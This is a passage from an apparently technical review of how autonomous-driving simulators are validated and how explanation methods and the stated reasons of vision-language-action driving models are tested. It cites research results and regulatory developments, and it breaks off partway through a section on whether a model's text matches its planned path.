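Engineers can compare raw data from real and simulated sensors, such as image brightness or the number of laser points that return from a pedestrian. A more useful check is to run the car's own detector on a real recording and on a simulated copy of the same scene, then compare the outputs. Neural reconstruction makes this possible on a large scale because it can render the view the real camera recorded.

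In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested object detectors on real driving images and on reconstructions of them. Training the detectors partly on reconstructed images narrowed the gap between the two sets of results, and sometimes improved the results on real images too. But retraining the detector changes the system under test, so the result applies to the car only if the car uses the retrained version.

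Equal detection rates can also hide differences between simulation and the road. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in the real recordings and 10 in the simulated copies. If only two of the missed pedestrians are the same, the simulated car detects and brakes for eight people whom the detector misses on the road.

### Vehicle motion

The simulated car's motion is the easiest part of the simulation to check. Engineers record the steering and brake commands of a real car on a track, give the same commands to the simulated car, and compare the two cars' speeds and positions over time.

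Small errors in a simulator can hide a collision. Suppose it assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², but on a damp road the car manages only 5.5. From 60 km/h, the car needs 25.3 metres to stop instead of 23.1. If the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the real one hits her at about 12 km/h.

An average over a whole drive can hide a large position error during a short manoeuvre. If the simulated position is wrong by 10 centimetres for most of a five-minute drive, and by 2 metres during ten seconds of hard braking, the average error is only 16 centimetres. Engineers therefore need to report the error separately for emergency manoeuvres.

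### Other road users

People do not behave exactly the same way twice, so a simulated driver can differ from a recorded one and still be realistic. Realism depends on whether the simulation produces each kind of behaviour about as often as real people do.

The best-known public measure comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Waymo launched in 2023. Each entrant's model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring then compares these versions with what the road users really did:

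- **Movement:** speed, acceleration and turning.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions.
- **Use of the road:** distance to the road's edge, and whether anyone leaves the road.

For each of these features, the scoring software sorts the simulated values into a histogram and uses it to look up the probability of the real value. If the real driver was travelling at 40 km/h, and 24 of the 32 simulated versions fall in the same speed band, that probability is about 0.75. The software then combines the features into one score between 0 and 1, using a weighted average that gives extra weight to collisions and leaving the road.

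The leading entries in 2025 scored just under 0.79, but this doesn't mean their traffic was 79% realistic. If drivers at a junction turn left half the time and right the other half, even a perfect model assigns a probability of only 0.5 to whichever turn the recorded driver made. The score is useful for ranking models, but it is not enough to establish whether a model is good enough for a safety claim.

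It has two other limits. Most of the recordings show ordinary driving, so a model can score well without simulating a driver who runs a red light at high speed. The recorded people were also reacting to the vehicles around them, so if a new release of the ADS brakes harder than the recorded car did, no recording shows how the driver behind it would have responded.

### Software and timing

In simulation, the driving software often runs on servers instead of the car's own computer. Engineers can measure the difference by feeding the same recorded data to both and comparing their outputs and delays. If the simulator leaves out a delay of 0.1 seconds, a real car braking from 60 km/h will travel 1.7 metres further than the simulated one before it stops.

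Waymo delays each piece of software by the 95th percentile of its running time, which is cautious for most calculations. But one calculation in 20 takes longer, and the slow ones may well cluster in crowded scenes, where the software has the most people to track.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that repeated runs of the same simulated test can also give different results. They treat this as separate from the reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure. If ten runs of the same simulated cut-in leave between 1 and 3 metres between the vehicles, a single real run that leaves 2 metres is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy. Engineers have to repeat both tests and compare the spread of results. Japan also raised reproducibility as one of its concerns about end-to-end systems in an October 2026 paper for a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that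 summarises documents on vehicle regulation.

### Separating the four parts

When a simulated run and a real one give different results, engineers can locate the cause by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used this approach on a small-scale vehicle with a camera and lidar. The study compared four set-ups: fully simulated tests, a physical vehicle in a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. It ran both a modular and an end-to-end driving system through indoor courses.

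If a fully simulated car stops in time for a virtual pedestrian, but a real car braking for the same virtual pedestrian stops too late, the error is probably in the vehicle model. If the car fails only with real sensor data, the sensor model is more likely the cause. A small indoor car is convenient for developing such comparisons, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from scaled-down vehicles do not automatically apply to full-size ones.

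### The same decision, including the same mistakes

A person cannot tell whether a simulated scene is good enough for a test just from how realistic it looks. An odd-coloured sky may not affect the car's braking. But a slight increase in the contrast between a dark coat and a dark road, too small for a person to notice, may let the detector find a pedestrian it would miss in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a real camera image beside a comparable simulated one and mark four visible differences, in overall appearance, the vehicle model, the road markings and the depiction of road users. They add that the effect of each difference on the car's behaviour needs separate investigation.

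Better image scores are still useful. Lindström and colleagues found that two standard measures of image similarity were strong indicators of how much a detector's results would differ between real and reconstructed scenes. But an indicator that works on average can miss individual cases, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat.

What matters for a safety claim is whether the ADS makes the same decision in both worlds, and that includes its wrong decisions.

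The direct way to check whether a simulated result holds on the road is to run the same test in simulation and on a track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont et al., 2020) did this with a real driverless car. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Of those that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. The simulator was therefore good at picking out tests worth running on the track, but it also gave false alarms and missed some failures. The study is now six years old and covered few cases, so its percentages are weak evidence about current simulators. It is still a useful model because it reports the two kinds of error separately.

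A single percentage for agreement can hide the error that matters. Suppose a developer runs 100 ordinary pedestrian tests on a track, with a dummy, and repeats each one in two simulators. The real car hits the dummy in two of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation and on the track | 98 | 88 |
| Safe in simulation, collision on the track | 2 | 0 |
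| Collision in simulation, safe on the track | 0 | 10 |
| Collision in both | 0 | 2 |
| Overall agreement | 98% | 90% |
| Real collisions reproduced | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Simulator A agrees with the track more often than Simulator B, but it is useless for finding this car's failures. A program that always printed "safe" would also agree with the track on 98 runs. Simulator B raises ten false alarms that waste engineers' time, but it reproduces both collisions.

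Two collisions are too few to establish much about simulator B either. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator reproduces at least 90% of real failures, a developer needs 29 real failures, all reproduced in simulation, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At two collisions per 100 runs, that would take about 1,450 ordinary track runs. Tests near the limit of what the car can do, where it often only just stops in time, would require far fewer runs.

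Paired runs also show how large a safety margin a simulated pass needs. Suppose the real car stops on average 0.3 metres closer to the dummy than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the simulated car has to stop at least 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.4 ≈ 1 metre from the dummy to give the real one a 95% chance of not touching it. If the simulated car stops only 20 centimetres away, that chance is about 40%.

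### What the UN rules require

The UN rules approved on 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Simulation credibility means justified confidence that a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it is meant to support. The framework has five parts, and the EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, already contains a similar one. The examples in the table are invented.

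| Part | What the manufacturer has to establish | Example for a pedestrian test |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Who built and ran the simulation, with which software version and which data | The braking data came from the current brakes, not an older model's |
| Analysis of errors | The simulation's assumptions, limits and uncertainties, and how much harm a wrong result could do | Grip on wet roads is known only to within 10% |
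| Verification | The code is correct and its calculations are precise enough | Halving the time step moves the stopping point by less than a centimetre |
| Validation | The results match reality closely enough for the intended use | The car brakes for the same dummies in simulation and on the track |
| Documentation | An assessor can trace each claim back to its evidence | The report identifies the runs behind each claim about pedestrians |

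A simulator that assumes dry asphalt can pass verification, because it solves its equations correctly, and still give the wrong stopping distance on a wet road. Only validation, which compares the simulator's results with reality, exposes that mistake. Under the EU framework, verification also includes a sensitivity analysis of the simulator's inputs. If a 10% change in grip turns a safe stop into a collision, but a 10% change in the pedestrian's height makes no difference, the engineers know to measure grip more carefully.

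The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits simulation because the accuracy it needs varies by test. An error of half a metre might be harmless in a motorway test but fatal in a test with a child between parked cars. It also makes the safety assessment depend heavily on the accuracy limit the manufacturer proposes and on how well the assessor can challenge it.

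Regulators have not yet settled several details. A UN working party has sent the draft guidance on interpreting the rules to its parent forum's November 2026 session, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In May, France held a workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters still needing agreement. An ISO standard for assessing virtual test environments is close to publication, but it does not cover the validation of individual sensor and vehicle-dynamics models, so a manufacturer will need other methods to check two of the four parts of the gap.

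### How virtual, track and road tests check one another

The UN rules combine virtual, track and real-world tests because each has a different weakness. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, but all the results may be wrong. On a track, engineers can check the simulator against the exact position of a test dummy and the exact speed of the car, but they can stage only a few situations. Road tests include real people and weather and reveal events nobody thought to simulate, but engineers can't repeat those events at will.

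In a well-designed programme, engineers first use simulation to find the conditions in which the car only just avoids a collision. They stage some of these on a track and compare the results with the simulation. They then use road recordings to check whether the speeds, gaps and behaviour in the simulated tests resemble real traffic. When something unexpected happens in a road test, they reconstruct it in simulation, check that the simulated car responds as the real one did, and vary the conditions to look for worse outcomes.

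Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check that the three kinds of test together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, takes this to mean that a developer must justify a gap in one kind of test or fill it with another. Filling a gap in simulation with a track test makes sense. Using simulation to fill a gap in track testing is riskier, because a simulated result can't replace the track test that would have shown whether to trust the simulator. The draft guidance offers several ways to evaluate coverage, with a footnote stating that none is robust alone (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

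Assessors can also run confirmatory tests, and a proposal for the guidance would allow these to be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain (the linked set of simulation programs). Virtual tests let an assessor examine cases too dangerous to stage, including some outside the operational design domain. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, an error in its sensor model affects both the original test and the confirmation, much as a common cause can disable two channels. A confirmation is independent only if part of it is run on a track or in a separately built simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every toolchain, which would at least help assessors recognise unsuitable tests.

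### Situations nobody has driven

Validation compares a simulator's results with real-world results, but developers most need simulation for situations they have never encountered in the real world. Whether validation in one set of conditions supports a claim about another depends on what makes the simulator accurate.

The case for extrapolating is strongest where physics governs the result. If the road's grip stays the same, braking distance grows with the square of speed, even at speeds nobody has tested. Extrapolation can also be reasonable when a new situation combines familiar parts. If engineers have validated the car's braking, its lidar in rain and its detection of cyclists, they have some reason to trust a simulation of a cyclist in the rain, even if no test car has encountered one. Without any extrapolation, a developer could make claims only about situations it had already tested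 on a road or track, which would defeat the purpose of simulation.

The case against it is that a model can match reality at every point tested and be wrong just beyond. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s², and engineers measure its stopping distance at 30, 40 and 50 km/h. A straight line fitted to the three results is within half a metre of each. At 60 km/h, the line gives 21.0 metres, but the car needs 23.1. The correct formula gives the right answer at all four speeds. Neural networks have no such formula, so a reconstruction method, a generative world model or a learned model of drivers' behaviour might fit its data for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. The ADS under test usually contains learned parts too.

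Validating the parts separately can also miss the way they interact. Rain may weaken the lidar signal from a cyclist, lengthen the stopping distance and make the cyclist swerve round a puddle, all at the same time. The sensor, braking and cyclist models might each be accurate enough alone, but their combined errors could make the simulation miss a collision.

The argument for extrapolation is therefore good for a somewhat higher speed or a steeper hill, weaker for a new combination of known conditions, and very weak for a new kind of object or behaviour. A test with Waymo's generated elephant might usefully reveal that the software responds badly, but if the simulated car stops safely, that is poor evidence that a real one would.

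Developers can test how far their simulator extrapolates by predicting results before they have the data. Before its cars first drive in Denver's snow, for example, Waymo could simulate those drives, record the predicted detection ranges and stopping distances, and compare them with what its test cars measure. Engineers could also use old recordings, building the simulator without night drives and then using it to predict them. If the errors grow only slightly, the developer has a reason to extrapolate to similar changes in conditions, with a larger safety margin.

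## What do heat maps, concepts and counterfactuals show about a driving policy?

Even a perfectly accurate simulator shows only what a car does, not why. If a car brakes when a woman is on a striped crossing, the driving policy may have responded to her, to the stripes, or to the brake lights of a car in the next lane. To find out which, engineers mostly use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the policy is trained.

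### Six ways to ask why the car braked

Let *b* be the braking that the policy commands at the crossing, here 5 m/s². A gradient heat map shows how much *b* would change if each pixel *i* became slightly brighter or darker, given by the derivative ∂*b*/∂*xᵢ*. If the largest values lie on the woman, she seems to be the reason for the braking, but a derivative describes only tiny changes. If the command has already reached its maximum, making her slightly fainter changes nothing, so the map can be blank where she stands even though she is the whole cause. The map also shows only location, so colour around her legs could come from her legs or from the stripes behind them.

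An attention map shows weights used inside the network. Some networks multiply the features from each part of the image by such a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A large weight on the woman means that the network passed her part of the image on to later layers, but those layers may not use it.

Region removal covers part of the image, reruns the policy and compares the results. If *b* drops to zero without the woman but stays at 5 without the stripes, that is direct evidence that she caused the braking. But if the policy brakes whenever it detects either a person or stripes, removing only one of them changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each set of regions in two ways: how much the planned path changes without that set, and how closely the policy reproduces the path from that set alone.

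The result also depends on what fills the removed region. A black rectangle on a crossing is unlike anything in the training data, and the car might brake for the rectangle. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats this as a fundamental limitation of removal tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that region size and the choice of filling affect the outcome.

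A counterfactual image avoids the gap by changing the scene realistically, for instance to the same crossing with nobody on it. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) describes such images as showing what would have to change for a classifier to change its prediction. The method's weakness is that the image editor may alter more than the engineer asked for.

A concept probe tests whether a network holds a piece of information. For example, engineers record the network's internal activations in scenes with and without pedestrians, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, probes could read the relevant content more than 99% of the time, and the fault was in the later part of the model that produces actions.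 To test whether a model uses a concept, engineers can push its activations in the direction the probe found and see what changes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this, but examines the model's written description of the scene, which may differ from how it would drive.

The last approach builds the explanation into the policy. A concept-based model first converts the image into readable quantities, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead", and a simple controller acts on those alone. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an earlier network of this kind, which output the lane's curvature and the distances to nearby lanes and cars, and reports that it lost at least 40% of its control accuracy as a result. Engineers can see how the controller uses each quantity,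 but the network that produces the quantities remains opaque. It might output "pedestrian" because it detected stripes. The controller also receives no information about anything the chosen quantities don't cover.

### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the best-known example of a false cue in driving. Developers train a network to copy human drivers from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the light is on in every frame except the first. A policy that brakes only when the light is on gets 29 of the 30 frames right, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

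De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and they use the dashboard only as an illustration. They tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the policy could observe. All the policies predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept out of training. When the policies were put in control, those that could observe the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do well, or failed completely.

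De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove little more than half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, and other problems with learning from history could have contributed. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can match recorded driving better and drive worse, so a developer cannot rule out a false cue by checking predictions against recordings.

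### Testing the heat maps

Kim and Canny ran an early test of whether attention maps identify the cues that affect a network's steering. Their network predicted steering from a single front camera, using about 16 hours of recordings, mostly from motorways in clear daylight. They grouped the bright areas of each attention map into clusters, blacked out each cluster in turn and measured how much the predicted steering changed. In two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the clusters had no real effect. For example, the attention maps highlighted trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, but the network's later layers did not use them.

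Filtering out those clusters makes the map more faithful, and adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. But blacking out one cluster at a time can also discard two real cues when either is enough on its own. The network didn't control the brakes, so the test provides no direct evidence about stopping for pedestrians.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps on image classifiers in two ways. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

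Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same when the parameters were random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. A map that outlines the woman on the crossing may therefore reflect only the edges in the image, rather than anything the network has learned.

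A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the task was designed so that only one of several objects determined the label. The earlier conclusions about particular methods are therefore less certain, and there is more reason to test a method on the driving network itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to the kind of network that finds pedestrians in a modular car.

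Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map is correct. A stricter check is to plant a false cue and see whether the map highlights it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, does this by marking training images of cars with a white square in one corner. The table shows the results for the network trained on those images.

| | Test images with the square | Test images without it |
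|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 63% |
| Gradient map peaks in that corner | 96% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in that corner | 100% | 92% |

Both methods found the cue almost every time it was present. When it was absent, the network still relied on that corner, but the gradient map peaked there in only 56% of images. The test was also easy in that the person reading the maps knew where to look. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that most analysts inspect maps one image at a time and assume a person could see the cue. Pooling maps over many images helps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averaged them over recognisable parts of each image and found false cues that hardly affected accuracy.

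### Faults in current driving models

Yang and colleagues tested whether removal maps can be used to predict bad plans. They made maps for three end-to-end planners with six cameras each, using the public nuScenes recordings, and measured how concentrated each map was in a few regions or cameras. These measures had a correlation of 0.30 with the error in the planned path. They were better at predicting which planned paths would overlap another object. When one such path was paired with a safe one, a risk score that used these measures was higher for the overlapping path 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for scores based only on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene.

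The maps therefore contain some information about risk, but they would make a poor alarm. If the scores of safe and dangerous paths follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the dangerous paths also flags about 42% of the safe ones. The test was also open-loop, meaning the planners produced paths for recorded scenes but never drove them.

More recent work uses a sparse autoencoder to examine the planner. This second network rewrites the planner's internal activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Engineers name a feature by inspecting the scenes that activate it most. They can then strengthen it or set it to zero and let the planner finish its calculation.

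*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applies this method to two planners, iPad and GTRS. In iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features. A safety case that relied on this camera to detect a fast-approaching vehicle would be wrong about the planner. GTRS scores each possible path separately for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other requirements. Features that respond to a car ahead also influenced its traffic-light score. This is useful in the recordings because a car stopped ahead often means a red light, but the cue is missing when the driverless car is first in the queue.

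The GTRS result gives engineers something specific to test, though it does not show that the planner runs red lights. The planner's score for obeying red lights was almost perfect, so the benchmark alone would not have led engineers to test this.

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three features to zero because they influenced several of the GTRS scores. The table shows how the driving scores changed, where 1 is the best possible score.

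| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner also beat the overall score of 0.524 it had before the researchers inserted the autoencoder. This is good evidence that the features influence driving, but weaker evidence that anyone understands them, because the researchers selected them for their effect on the scores rather than for a known meaning. Part of the improvement came from the car driving more cautiously and making 16% less progress. The "car ahead" feature, which the researchers single out for its effect on the traffic-light score, was not one of the three features used.

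### From sampled scenes to a general claim

One clear case is enough to establish a fault. If realistically erasing the stripes stops the car from braking for a woman in plain view, the policy depends on a false cue in that scene. Explaining a sample of scenes cannot establish that no such fault exists anywhere in the operational design domain. Suppose engineers examine 3,000 randomly chosen scenes and find no false cue. By the zero-failure bound, they can be 95% confident that false cues affect fewer than 0.1% of scenes, but only if their method never misses one. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. For a real driving policy, nobody knows what fraction the method misses, because there is no list of the cues the policy actually uses against which to check the maps.

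A defender of these methods could reply that interventions provide stronger evidence than inspecting heat maps. Engineers could erase the stripes from 3,000 random recordings of pedestrians on crossings and rerun the policy on each. If the car still brakes in every one, they can be 95% confident that erasing the stripes would prevent braking in fewer than 0.1% of such scenes. Ordinary pass rates could not support this general claim.

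The reply is right about the stripes, but it leaves other cues untested. Testers have to suspect a cue before they can erase it, and the policy might depend on a combination, such as a kerb and a street light. The limit also allows frequent failures in a large fleet. If the fleet's cars meet 10,000 pedestrians a day away from crossings, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean ten failures a day. And the claim holds only if the policy responds to an edited image as it would to a real street.

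*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) shows how far current methods are from meeting these conditions. The planner it examines uses one front camera, the intended route and the car's recent motion. In one experiment, the researchers combined each of 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily. Route and motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the planner's internal features, and the image played a part in only the remaining third. This general result from interventions is a reason to check for the kind of false cue de Haan and colleagues described. But the shares depend on the motion histories the researchers chose, and they measure changes in internal features, not in braking.

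In a second experiment, also open-loop, they used an image editor to change traffic lights and add or remove objects such as stop signs and pedestrians, producing 615 edited scenes. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. The researchers then measured how each feature responded to edits that should make the car stop, and how strengthening that feature affected braking. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. Their correlation was 0.17, which means one effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. The features have some connection to braking, but an engineer could not predict the car's response from them.

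The edits sometimes failed. In one case, the editor added a stop sign but also deleted parked cars. In another, it added a clearly visible stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. Gagvani and colleagues list the second case as a failure of their editing method, but the planner could equally be at fault. A developer who discarded such cases as failed edits could miss the most important results.

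Developers can rule out a false cue in every scene by removing it from the policy's inputs. A policy that never receives an image of the dashboard can't brake because of the dashboard light, and developers don't need to test a sample of scenes to show this. Removing a cue works only for information the car can do without, so developers can't remove painted lines from the inputs of a car that has to stay in its lane.

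### Engineers, investigators and passengers

Engineers need explanations that help them fix the policy. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a heat map may not satisfy the developers of a steering system. A heat map that highlights a pedestrian's legs gives them little to change, whereas learning that the policy ignores the rear camera points them to a specific problem in the training. They can also tolerate false leads, because they can test each suspected cue in simulation.

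Crash investigators need to explain only one event, so the problem of unsampled scenes matters less to them. In the Uber and Cruise crashes, they could trace the errors through the labels the software assigned to each object. An end-to-end policy may produce no such labels. Investigators could instead replay the recorded sensor data through the same software version, remove a suspected cue and see whether the car would have braked. They would need access to the network as well as the recordings, and they would have to edit the scene in several ways to check that the editing itself did not cause the result. Some driving models also output reasons for their actions, which investigators would have to test in the same way. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests such reasons by deleting the object mentioned in the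 model's output.

Passengers mostly want to know what the car is doing and whether to worry. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) measured how explanations affect their confidence. In an online experiment, 232 people in the United States watched short simulated drives, each in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but its explanation was correct, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the action and the reason.

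Wrong explanations lowered every rating, including confidence in the car's driving ability, although the driving had not changed. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, the average score for comfort with relying on the car fell from 4.59 with correct explanations to 3.48 when only the reason was wrong and 2.71 when both parts of the explanation were wrong. The participants had an average age of 23.6 and watched videos instead of riding in a car. Each participant saw all three versions of a drive, which may have made the errors easier to notice.

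If people's confidence can fall while the driving stays the same, it does not measure safety. People can also trust a system too much. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research on other AI systems in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. A passenger who reads "slowing for pedestrian" on the dashboard cannot tell whether the policy detected the pedestrian or the stripes.

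## Do a driving model's stated reasons match how it drives?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces driving actions, often accompanied by text. It can generate the message "slowing for pedestrian" itself. If its stated reasons were faithful, engineers could read the cause of each manoeuvre instead of inferring it from a heat map. But a network trained on human explanations can learn to produce sentences that suit the scene but do not affect how it drives.

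### From images to words to a path

The British company Wayve first used language only for commentary. According to Wayve's *Robot car talk*, its 2023 model LINGO-1 was an "open-loop driving commentator" that answered questions about a scene and the driving decisions. Its successor, LINGO-2, combines language and driving in one model. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, it feeds camera images and information about the road's speed rules into a language model. In an announcement carried by Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, Wayve calls LINGO-2 the first such model tested on public roads. Waymo's research model EMMA also generates language and a driving plan in one end-to-end system.

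NVIDIA has published much more about how its Alpamayo models work. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes three steps:

1. An encoder converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes in sequence.
2. The language model generates a short reason, one token at a time, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk."
3. A second network, the action expert, starts with random values for acceleration and steering and refines them into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

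The order matters because each step can use only what came before it. A reason can influence the path only if the model generates it first, and even then the action expert may not use it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's action expert has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images, the motion history and the prompt. Information about the pedestrian can therefore affect braking even if the action expert doesn't use the sentence about her.

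Other designs connect text and path differently. AutoVLA generates its text and then its path as tokens in one sequence. ORION's planner receives a set of numbers from the language model instead of the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text, and both come from the same visual features.

### Where the reasons come from

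NVIDIA built a training set of 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons for the driver's actions. The company found that earlier datasets often contained vague advice such as "be cautious", or irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some reasons in those datasets cited events that happened after the driver had acted, because the labellers had watched the whole clip.

To avoid this, NVIDIA's labellers usually start half a second before the car reacts. They identify possible causes using only the previous two seconds of video, then watch the next six to see what the driver did, and choose that decision from a fixed list. People verify about a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest. The driver's reason for braking isn't available to either, so the labels record what a careful observer would consider the cause. The driving model therefore learns to give convincing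 reasons that may not be the true ones.

Training on these reasons did improve driving. In difficult recorded scenes, the error in the predicted path was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for the same model trained on the same scenes without reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% instead of 17%. Close encounters fell only from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

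*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, whether or not it is faithful. NVIDIA's results show only that the reasoning is functional. Learning to give reasons might improve the model's internal features even if the action expert doesn't use those reasons. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The predicted paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

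### Changing the reason

Researchers can directly test whether a reason affects the path by editing the reason, keeping the images the same, and having the model plan again. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports this test on four models, using 799 scenes from one dataset (DriveLM) and 349 from another (PhysicalAI-AV). The researchers deleted the reason in some runs and had a language model rewrite the decision in others, for instance from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right.

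Even a harmless rewording shifts the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted that effect. They also blanked the cameras to provide a scale for comparison. The table shows the average distance between the original and new paths.

| Model and dataset | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
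| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Changing the decision stated in ORION's text affected its path no more than rewording it did. AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text said. Alpamayo 1.5, a 2026 successor to R1, was the most sensitive to content. Deleting its stated reason barely changed its path, perhaps because it could infer the same decision from the images, but a contradictory reason did change the path. Alpamayo 1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning and the tested version of R1 had not, which may explain part of the difference between them.

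The researchers conclude that the coupling is weak, since even the largest effect of changing a reason's meaning was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking every camera is a drastic change. In the same test, changing the reason's meaning moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path an average of 2.1 metres more than rewording it did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. The reason therefore has a real but partial influence on this model's path.

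A car that always followed the text would also be dangerous. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while a pedestrian is in view, the car should still brake. Direct access to the images lets it do so, but also means the text may not be why it brakes.

A smaller experiment appears to contradict the result for Alpamayo 1.5. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's stated reasons with mutually inconsistent ones and found that its path did not change. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the model can ignore its reasoning text, not that it usually does.

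### Agreement is not proof of cause

A simpler test compares the direction in the text with the direction of the path. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance.

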